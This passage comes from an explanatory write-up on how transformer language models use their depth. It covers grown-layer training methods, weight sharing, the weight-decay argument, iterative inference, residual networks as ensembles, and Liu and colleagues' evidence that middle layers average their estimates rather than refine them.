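They compared both methods with ordinary training and with LN-Scaling, which shrinks the normalised inputs of deeper layers to help those layers contribute more. The table shows results for the 24-layer models, which have 1.7 billion parameters. Loss is the average error in predicting held-out text, so lower is better. The synthetic tasks include copying words and looking up the values of variables.

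| Training method | Loss | Maths word problems | Synthetic reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.96 | 13.8% | 34.8% |
| LN-Scaling | 1.97 | 11.0% | 44.4% |
| MIDAS | 1.97 | 16.1% | 40.9% |
| LIDAS | 1.96 | 18.6% | 47.3% |

Both grown models had higher depth scores than the ordinary model, and skipping their late layers reduced accuracy more than skipping the ordinary model's did. On one of the variable tasks, the ordinary model's tuned-lens predictions had almost reached their final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models' predictions kept improving up to the last layer. The grown models used about 77% as much training computation as the ordinary model.

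Skipping layers also revealed a pattern that repeats in each block of four layers in the middle of the grown networks. Within a block, skipping the second layer usually caused the greatest disruption, often in the third layer, which depended directly on almost all the layers before it, including those in earlier blocks. This is direct evidence that later layers build on what earlier layers computed, and the pattern recurs in blocks beyond the midpoint.

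The blocks also seem to perform similar computations. Swapping two neighbouring blocks of four layers harmed a grown model much less than an ordinary one. Reversing four consecutive layers did much more damage, particularly when the reversal crossed the boundary between blocks. The order of layers within a block therefore matters more than the order of the blocks, as we would expect if the model had learned to repeat roughly the same short procedure.

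Greater use of late layers does not fully explain the better reasoning scores. LN-Scaling produced a lower depth score than ordinary training but did better than both ordinary training and MIDAS on the synthetic tasks. Copying layers may help in other ways, for example by making a useful operation available at several depths. The comparison does show that two networks with the same architecture and nearly the same loss can differ greatly in how much they depend on their late layers.

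### Sharing weights between layers

In an ordinary transformer, a mechanism learned in layer 5 is not available in layer 25 unless the model learns it again there. MoEUT, a mixture-of-experts universal transformer, avoids this by using the same weights at several depths. To compare the two designs, Csordás and colleagues trained one model of each from scratch on arithmetic, both with about 244 million parameters.

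Csordás and colleagues also varied what the models had to predict. In one version of the training, the models learned to predict every token, including those in the question, and in the other, only the answer. Questions are mostly unpredictable, and the researchers suspected that modelling this uncertainty takes up layers that could otherwise help solve the problem.

When the ordinary transformer was trained to predict the questions as well as the answers, it made little use of the second half of its layers for solving problems, much like the pretrained language models. It used more layers when it was trained to predict only the answers. MoEUT used more of its depth in both cases. In all the models trained from scratch, later steps of a problem tended to use deeper layers, most visibly in MoEUT.

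The evidence is only exploratory, because it comes from examining four problems by hand, one of which all the models got wrong. MoEUT also did not always outperform the ordinary transformer. On multiplication and division problems longer than those in training, MoEUT scored 63% and the ordinary transformer 48% when trained only on answers. But when both models had also learned to predict questions, MoEUT scored 36% and the ordinary transformer 41%.

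### Where composition appears

In standard language models, the best evidence that many layers build on earlier ones comes from the first half of the network. Layers there change what later layers compute, including at later tokens. In the second half, most layers add to the current prediction using information already present, and they depend on one another much less.

However, some attention heads well past the midpoint still use earlier results, including the name-copying heads in GPT-2 small and the look-ahead head in the chess network. Ten maths problems might never activate such a specialised late circuit, even if the researchers record the largest effect at any token. Qwen 3 32B and the grown models also show composition well beyond the midpoint, so the depth at which it becomes rare depends on the model and its training as well as the task.

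## Why would a network spread its work over many layers?

In the second half of a standard language model, most layers depend little on one another, yet many of them contribute to the prediction. Researchers have proposed several reasons why training would produce such a network, including the penalty on large weights, the way residual connections carry the training signal, and the benefit of averaging many estimates.

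### The weight-decay argument

Developers usually train transformers with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. This is almost the same as adding a penalty to the loss that is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist argues that this penalty pushes a model to spread a computation over as many layers as possible, because a sum of squares is smaller than the square of the sum.

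Suppose a model has to change the hidden state by a total of d in some direction, and each layer's penalty is the square of the change it makes. Making the whole change in one layer costs d². Making n changes of size d/n costs

n × (d/n)² = d²/n

A change of size 6 therefore costs 36 in one layer but only 6 when six layers share it.

nostalgebraist combined this with a second point. Residual connections make it easy for a layer to leave the state alone, so neighbouring layers tend to keep the same encoding. Together the two points would explain why logit-lens readouts change smoothly. They would not explain the jump after GPT-2's first layer, as nostalgebraist acknowledged, because a penalty on large changes should discourage that jump too.

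### The penalty in a block with two matrices

The calculations in this subsection are an independent check on the argument and do not come from the post.

A penalty of d² is right for a block that multiplies its input by a single matrix, because doubling the output means doubling every weight, which quadruples the sum of squares. But an MLP block multiplies by two matrices with a nonlinear function between them, and an attention head also uses two matrices in succession to turn what it reads into what it writes.

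Let a and b be the sizes of the two matrices, each measured as the square root of the sum of its squared weights, and choose units so that the update has size ab. The penalty is a² + b². Since (a - b)² cannot be negative, a² + b² is at least 2ab, and it equals 2ab when a = b. The least penalty for an update of size d is therefore 2d. If n layers each make an update of size d/n, the total is

n × 2(d/n) = 2d

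If the output scales with the product of two matrices, splitting the update over several layers doesn't reduce the penalty. With k matrices, the smallest penalty for an update of size d is k × d^(2/k), and splitting the update evenly over n layers multiplies that penalty by n^(1 - 2/k).

| Matrices multiplied together | Least penalty for one layer | Penalty when ten layers share the update |
|---|---|---|
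| 1 | d² | One tenth as much |
| 2 | 2d | The same |
| 3 | 3d^(2/3) | 2.2 times as much |

The last row matters because the MLP blocks in Llama and Qwen models multiply the outputs of two matrices before applying a third. For these blocks, weight decay could favour concentrating the change in one layer.

These results assume that the output scales exactly with each matrix, which is only approximately true for most nonlinear functions, and that every layer can produce the same change from the input it receives. They also count only the weights that write the update. An attention head needs further weights to determine which positions it attends to. If those add a fixed amount c to the sum of squares in each layer, the total for n layers is nc + 2d, which is smallest for a single layer. The results leave out normalisation too. Because the model normalises the last hidden state, shrinking the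 embedding and every update together would not change its predictions. Weight decay may still encourage spreading in real models, but the sum-of-squares argument does not establish this.

If the penalty is neutral, the starting weights can determine how the layers share the work. Suppose the output is the sum of the layers' contributions, and each contribution is a product of two equal weights. Every layer receives the same error signal, so each small training step multiplies all the contributions by the same factor, as does weight decay. Layers that start with equal contributions therefore stay equal, and a contribution that starts ten times as large as the others stays ten times as large. Since developers usually initialise all layers in much the same way, training could spread a change widely without any pressure to do so.

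### Iterative inference

In this simple case, the layers share the work because the residual connections carry one error signal to all of them. In *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017) developed a more general argument from the same architecture. They studied image classifiers, but the derivation applies to any residual network.

Let Loss(h) be the loss that results from applying the final classifier directly to a state h, and let g be the gradient of that loss, the direction in which it rises fastest. A small update f changes the loss by about f · g, the dot product of the two vectors. The terms left out grow with the square of the update, so they matter little if the update is small. Adding up the changes from layer i to the last layer gives

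Loss(h_L) ≈ Loss(h_i) + sum of f_l · g_(l-1), for l from i + 1 to L

Training can lower the loss on the left by making the dot products negative, so that each update points partly against the gradient. If the gradient has length 2, an update of length 0.1 with a cosine of -0.5 reduces the loss by about 0.1. Jastrzębski and colleagues call this iterative inference and compare it to gradient descent on the hidden state.

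The derivation assumes small updates, so it cannot explain why updates are small. It also requires only the sum of the layers' dot products to be negative, not each one. A layer may write an essential result in a direction that the final classifier ignores, as layer 5 does in the slow-copy network. That layer's dot product is then zero, and the benefit appears in the dot products of the later layers that use the result.

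Jastrzębski and colleagues tested the prediction on four network designs trained to recognise small pictures. The average cosine between a block's update and the gradient was negative for every block, and more strongly so for later ones. In two of the designs, the first block's update was also up to twice as long as the state it was added to. Removing that block ruined the network's performance, while removing most later blocks had little effect. The researchers concluded that the early blocks build new representations and the later ones refine them. Many of the corrections near the end were to borderline pictures, where a change of less than 10% in probability would reverse the answer.

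If the later blocks all perform the same kind of step, one block applied repeatedly should be able to replace them. Repeating the last block of a 110-layer network 20 more times, with its output scaled down, raised accuracy on about 51 borderline test pictures from 43% to 53%, although the average loss on the test set increased. Training a network to reuse the same weights in its later blocks failed at first, partly because the activations grew out of control. With separate normalisation for each repetition, the shared network had a test error of 6.62%, compared with 6.99% for a 38-layer network with about as many parameters and 6.13% for the ordinary 110-layer network, which has three times as many. The later steps are thus similar enough for one set of weights to perform them with only slightly more error.

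In Pythia 6.9B, Belrose and colleagues found negative cosines between layer updates and the loss gradient, none larger than 0.05 in size. These are compatible with either refinement or averaging. If two neighbouring updates each have a cosine of -0.05 with the same gradient and are otherwise unrelated, their cosine with each other is 0.0025. Every layer can therefore reduce the loss while neighbouring updates are almost at right angles, in which case the hidden state would not follow a smooth path.

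### Residual networks as ensembles

A year earlier, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, had proposed that such networks resemble a large collection of shallow ones. Substituting the update equation into itself for a network with three blocks gives

h_3 = h_0 + f_1(h_0) + f_2(h_0 + f_1(h_0)) + f_3(h_0 + f_1(h_0) + f_2(h_0 + f_1(h_0)))

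At each block, information can pass through the block or go around it, so three blocks create eight paths from input to output, and n blocks create 2^n. In a network with 54 blocks, more than 95% of the paths go through 19 to 35 blocks. A network without residual connections has only one path, through every layer.

Veit and colleagues compared the two designs by deleting layers from trained image classifiers. Deleting any layer of a conventional 15-layer network reduced its accuracy to chance. Deleting one block of the 54-block residual network usually made no noticeable difference, and the error rose smoothly as they deleted more blocks or shuffled their order. With ten blocks missing, the error rate was still around 20%, although only about a thousandth (2^-10) of the paths remained, not the millionth given in the paper.

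Deleting a block removes a larger share of long paths than of short ones. If one of 54 blocks is missing, 91% of the paths that use five blocks survive, but only 26% of those that use 40. A network that relies mainly on short paths will therefore tolerate deletion better. To find out which paths matter in training, the researchers measured the gradient that reaches the input along paths of different lengths, and found that it shrank roughly exponentially with length. Almost all of the gradient came from paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of all paths. They then trained a new network using a random 23 of its 54 blocks at a time, so that most of the paths in use were about that length. Its error was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for ordinary training, which is not a significant difference.

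If the training signal arrives mainly through short paths, each block learns to be useful without a long chain of other blocks, which may be why the work is spread over many layers. But a path through 17 blocks is still long enough for a lot of composition, and an induction head needs a path through only two. The paths also share weights, and because the blocks are nonlinear, the output is not simply the sum of what each path would produce. Veit and colleagues acknowledge that these networks are not strict ensembles.

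Having many paths doesn't guarantee robustness either. The hidden-chain network described earlier has residual connections and 2^21 paths, yet deleting any one of its layers usually makes the answer wrong. So the robustness of real residual networks comes from what they learn as well as from their architecture.

### How Liu and colleagues told the three uses of depth apart

Liu and colleagues looked for signs that would show which use of depth dominates in language models. The table gives their expectations.

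| Observation | Composition | Refinement | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates for simple inputs | Stop early | Continue through the middle layers | Continue through the middle layers |
| Effect of a deeper network | Early layers stay alike and new layers add new steps | Each update is smaller | Each update is smaller |
| Neighbouring updates | No single prediction | Similar directions | Weakly related directions |
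| Loss due to limited depth | Depends on the data | Proportional to 1/depth³ after full training | Proportional to 1/depth |

One experiment ran about two million tokens of web text through Pythia-410m, which has 24 layers, and measured the angle between each token's successive hidden states. The first and last layers turned the state by nearly 90 degrees. For most tokens, the layers in between turned it by much smaller and fairly equal angles.

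To count these tokens, Liu and colleagues treated each token's 24 angles as one point and plotted the points along their two main directions of variation, where they formed two clusters. For comparison, they added two artificial points, one for a token that turns by about 26 degrees in every middle layer and one for a token that stops turning early. The cluster near the first artificial point contained 99.6% of the tokens. The other 0.4% resembled the token that stops early, and the ones the researchers checked were the first tokens of documents.

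The first token's hidden state probably stops turning early because it is so long, although stopping early is also the expected sign of composition. In the same model, Gahtan and colleagues found that this state could be 42 times as long as a typical one, and updates of ordinary size barely change the direction of such a long vector.

Across Pythia models of different depths, the average angle by which a middle layer turned the hidden state was roughly proportional to 1/depth. Adding unrelated updates would not produce this on its own. If the updates were orthogonal and of equal length, layer l would turn the state by about 1/√l radians, so going from 12 to 24 layers would reduce the average angle by a factor of about 1.4, not the factor of 2 that 1/depth implies. But the deeper Pythia models are mostly also wider, so depth may not be the only cause. Qwen 2.5 models gave similar results.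 OPT models differed somewhat, in that their clusters were less distinct and their last layer did not turn the state by a large angle.

Under composition, a deeper model should keep the same early steps and add new ones, so updates that shrink as models get deeper count against it. The even angles are weaker evidence against composition, because the hidden-chain network could produce them too. Each of its layers could write its result in a new direction and with equal strength for every prompt, which would make the updates equal in size and at right angles to each other even though each step depends on the one before.

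The angle between neighbouring updates was typically large, which is evidence for averaging rather than refinement. But Liu and colleagues did not consider this result decisive, because they did not know how large the angle would be in a network known to refine or to average.

### How the loss falls with depth

Liu and colleagues next estimated how much of a language model's loss comes from having too few layers. They used results reconstructed from a well-known set of training runs by DeepMind, the Chinchilla models, and fitted

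loss = c_m/m^α_m + c_l/l^α_l + c_D/D^α_D + L_0

Here m is the width of the residual stream, l the number of layers, D the amount of training data, and L_0 the loss that no model can avoid. The fitted depth exponent was 1.2 ± 0.3, so doubling the depth would roughly halve the part of the loss due to limited depth. The exponents for width and data were 0.98 ± 0.08 and 0.30 ± 0.01. The formula predicted the loss with an average error of 0.4%, including on data held out from the fit. Leaving out the first and last layers, which behave differently, gave a depth exponent of 1.1 ± 0.2.

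These fits excluded the 40 results with the highest loss, mostly from early in training, and used the other 203. Liu and colleagues chose to exclude 40 after trying different numbers and comparing the standard errors, though excluding more changed the estimates little. When they repeatedly resampled the 203 results and fitted them again, the depth exponent averaged 1.01 with a standard deviation of 0.02. That is much smaller than the standard error of 0.3, possibly because the optimisation started from similar values each time and did not explore other solutions.

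Width and depth also rise together in the Chinchilla models, which makes their effects hard to separate. Depth is roughly proportional to width to the power 0.67, so a depth term with an exponent of 1.2 falls like width to the power -0.8, close to the fitted width term. The estimate therefore depends on the models that depart from this trend.

If both exponents are 1, the best use of a fixed number of parameters N is to make width proportional to depth. N is roughly proportional to m²l, so both terms then fall as N^(-1/3). This agrees with the exponent of 0.34 that the original Chinchilla analysis found for model size.

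### Why averaging gives 1/depth and refinement 1/depth³

Both predictions start from the difference e between the network's final state and the ideal one. The loss is at its minimum at the ideal state, so its slope there is zero, and for small e the extra loss is proportional to e². The exponents depend on how e shrinks as layers are added.

In averaging, each of l layers attempts the whole transformation and contributes 1/l of its estimate:

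1. A layer's estimate has an error of typical size σ (sigma), so its contribution has an error of σ/l.
2. If the errors are independent, their squares add up to l × σ²/l² = σ²/l.
3. The typical difference e is therefore σ/√l, and the extra loss is proportional to 1/l.

In the earlier example, where each layer estimates a logit, going from 25 layers to 100 reduces the typical error from 0.2 to 0.1 and cuts the extra loss to a quarter. This benefit depends on the layers' errors being independent. If every pair of errors had a correlation of 0.1, the extra loss would stay above 10% of its single-layer value however many layers the model had.

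In refinement, the network follows a smooth path in l straight steps:

1. Each step covers 1/l of the path, over which the direction of the path changes by an amount proportional to 1/l.
2. A straight step therefore misses the path by an amount proportional to 1/l × 1/l = 1/l².
3. If the errors are independent, l of them add up to about √l × 1/l² = 1/l^1.5.
4. The extra loss is the square of this, which is proportional to 1/l³.

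If all the errors point the same way, the exponent is 2 instead, because the errors add up to l × 1/l² = 1/l. This happens in the exponential decay described earlier, where ten steps end about 0.019 below the right value and a hundred steps about 0.0019 below it. The fitted exponent of 1.2 is six standard errors below 3 but fewer than three standard errors below 2.

The refinement calculation also assumes that training has found the best step for each layer. If it has not, each layer adds an error proportional to 1/l on top of the error from taking straight steps. These training errors accumulate as they do in averaging, so incompletely trained refinement also gives a loss proportional to 1/depth.

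### Students that learn from smooth and random teachers

Liu and colleagues tested the predictions on small residual networks without attention. A teacher network with 128 layers turned random input vectors into probabilities over 128 outcomes, and student networks with 6 to 48 layers learned to reproduce those probabilities. One kind of teacher used the same weights in every layer, so its hidden state followed a smooth path. The other kind had independent random weights in each layer, so its hidden state moved more like a random walk. They also varied a "temperature" that controlled how peaked the teacher's probabilities were.

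With independent weights, the students' depth exponent was close to 1 at every temperature. As in the language models, their updates were even across layers, shrank as 1/depth, and were nearly at right angles to those of neighbouring layers.

With repeated weights, the exponent rose from 1 at low temperature to 3 at high temperature. The difference came from incomplete training at low temperature, where the targets were sharply peaked and the students learned so slowly that they did not converge even after 80,000 steps. At high temperature, the exponent started near 1 and approached 3 as the students converged.

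In a further check, each layer of a modified student network first estimated the state halfway through its step, then used that estimate to choose the step. This is a standard way to follow a smooth path more accurately. The change raised the exponent to about 4 for smooth teachers and left it near 1 for random ones. A similar change to a language model's layers could help distinguish refinement from averaging.

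Liu and colleagues conclude from these results and the language-model measurements that most layers of language models probably work by averaging. In their lay summary, they compare the layers to a committee of similar experts who vote, rather than a chain of specialists. They suggest that residual connections favour this arrangement, and that next-token prediction may not follow any smooth path that the layers could refine.

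The exponents are weaker evidence against refinement than they appear. Developers rarely train large language models to convergence, and next-word probabilities are often sharply peaked. Under these conditions, refinement also gave an exponent of 1. Liu and colleagues set this possibility aside because they were interested in what remains after training converges. The angles are also inconclusive. Neighbouring updates were more alike in students of smooth teachers than in students of random ones, but the angle was far from zero even with smooth teachers.

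Liu and colleagues trained the small networks without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and the students of random teachers still spread their updates evenly. Weight decay is therefore not necessary for spreading, at least in networks this small.

### Groups of layers with different functions

Liu and colleagues allow for a weaker form of composition. Layers might form groups with different functions, and the layers within a group might average their estimates. Once a model has enough layers for every function, extra layers would make the groups larger, and the loss would still fall as 1/depth. The four stages that Lad and colleagues propose would fit this description.

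As an illustration, they repeated the causal-tracing experiment on the Space Needle in six Pythia models. Only the largest, with 12 billion parameters and 36 layers, gave a useful result, because the others gave "Seattle" almost no probability even without noise. In that model, restoring the state at any of the three tokens of "The Space Needle" recovered much of the probability of "Seattle" in an earlier group of layers, and restoring the state at "downtown" did so in a later group.

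Within each group, the recovered probability fluctuated from layer to layer. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that several layers hold noisy, redundant versions of the same information. But restoring a hidden state does not identify the layers that produced it, so a single layer could still have recalled the fact. The experiment also used only one sentence and one set of random noise, which might explain the fluctuations.

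The researchers also compared their result with published traces from models with 28, 44 and 48 layers, and found that the groups took up a roughly constant share of the depth. This is consistent with groups that grow as models get deeper, although the models differ in other ways too.

### Are the layers' updates related or not?

Liu and colleagues find that neighbouring updates are only weakly related, whereas Gahtan and colleagues attribute the high similarity of hidden states largely to correlated updates. Both studies include Pythia-410m and use web text, but their findings are compatible because the two measures can give completely different results.

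Liu and colleagues compare the directions of two updates at one token, while Gahtan and colleagues use CKA, which compares the pattern of updates across many passages. Suppose one layer moves the state up for sport passages and down for law passages, and the next moves it right for sport and left for law. The two updates are at right angles for every passage, but CKA is 1 because both layers separate the passages in the same way. Conversely, if two layers add the same constant vector to every state along with small unrelated changes, their updates point in nearly the same direction, but CKA is close to 0 because it subtracts the constant, leaving only the unrelated changes.

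Averaging over the tokens of each passage, as Gahtan and colleagues do, can also make updates from different layers look more alike. Suppose the updates from two layers each have a part of length 0.2 that reflects the passage's topic and is the same at every token and in both layers, plus a part of length 1 that is unrelated across tokens and layers. At a single token, the cosine between the two updates is about 0.04, an angle of 88 degrees. Averaging over 512 tokens shrinks the unrelated part to a length of about 0.04 but leaves the topic part unchanged, so the cosine rises to 0.95.

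Gahtan and colleagues also applied their effective-depth formula directly to the updates. For 32 artificial, unrelated updates, it gave 26% of the layer count rather than 100%, because CKA is slightly positive even for unrelated data in a limited sample. In real models, the values for updates were in the same low range as those for hidden states, which are mostly below 10%. By this measure, the updates are clearly correlated across passages.

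Neither result requires learned cooperation between layers. Even layers with random weights tend to give similar updates to similar passages, which raises CKA, but at any one token the updates from different layers will usually be nearly at right angles to each other. A Pythia model with random weights would be a useful baseline for the angles that Liu and colleagues measured.

Training can make hidden states less alike. In Pythia-1.4B, effective depth was about 44% below the orthogonal-update reference after 2 billion tokens and 26% below it after 300 billion. In the OLMo-2 models, the shortfall stayed near 40% throughout training. The Pythia result would be surprising if training mainly taught every layer to make the same estimate, though these figures measure the hidden states directly and the updates only indirectly.

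The averaging explanation depends on the correlation between the layers' errors, which neither study measured. Suppose each update consists of a shared estimate of length 1 and an independent error of length k. The cosine between two updates is then 1/(1 + k²), so the error is three times as long as the estimate if the cosine is 0.1, and about ten times as long if it is 0.01. Nearly perpendicular updates therefore fit averaging only if each update is mostly error. Otherwise, much of each update must be doing something different from the neighbouring layer's update. Researchers could distinguish these cases by measuring how much each layer adds to the logits of competing tokens and checking whether different layers overestimate the same tokens on the same texts.
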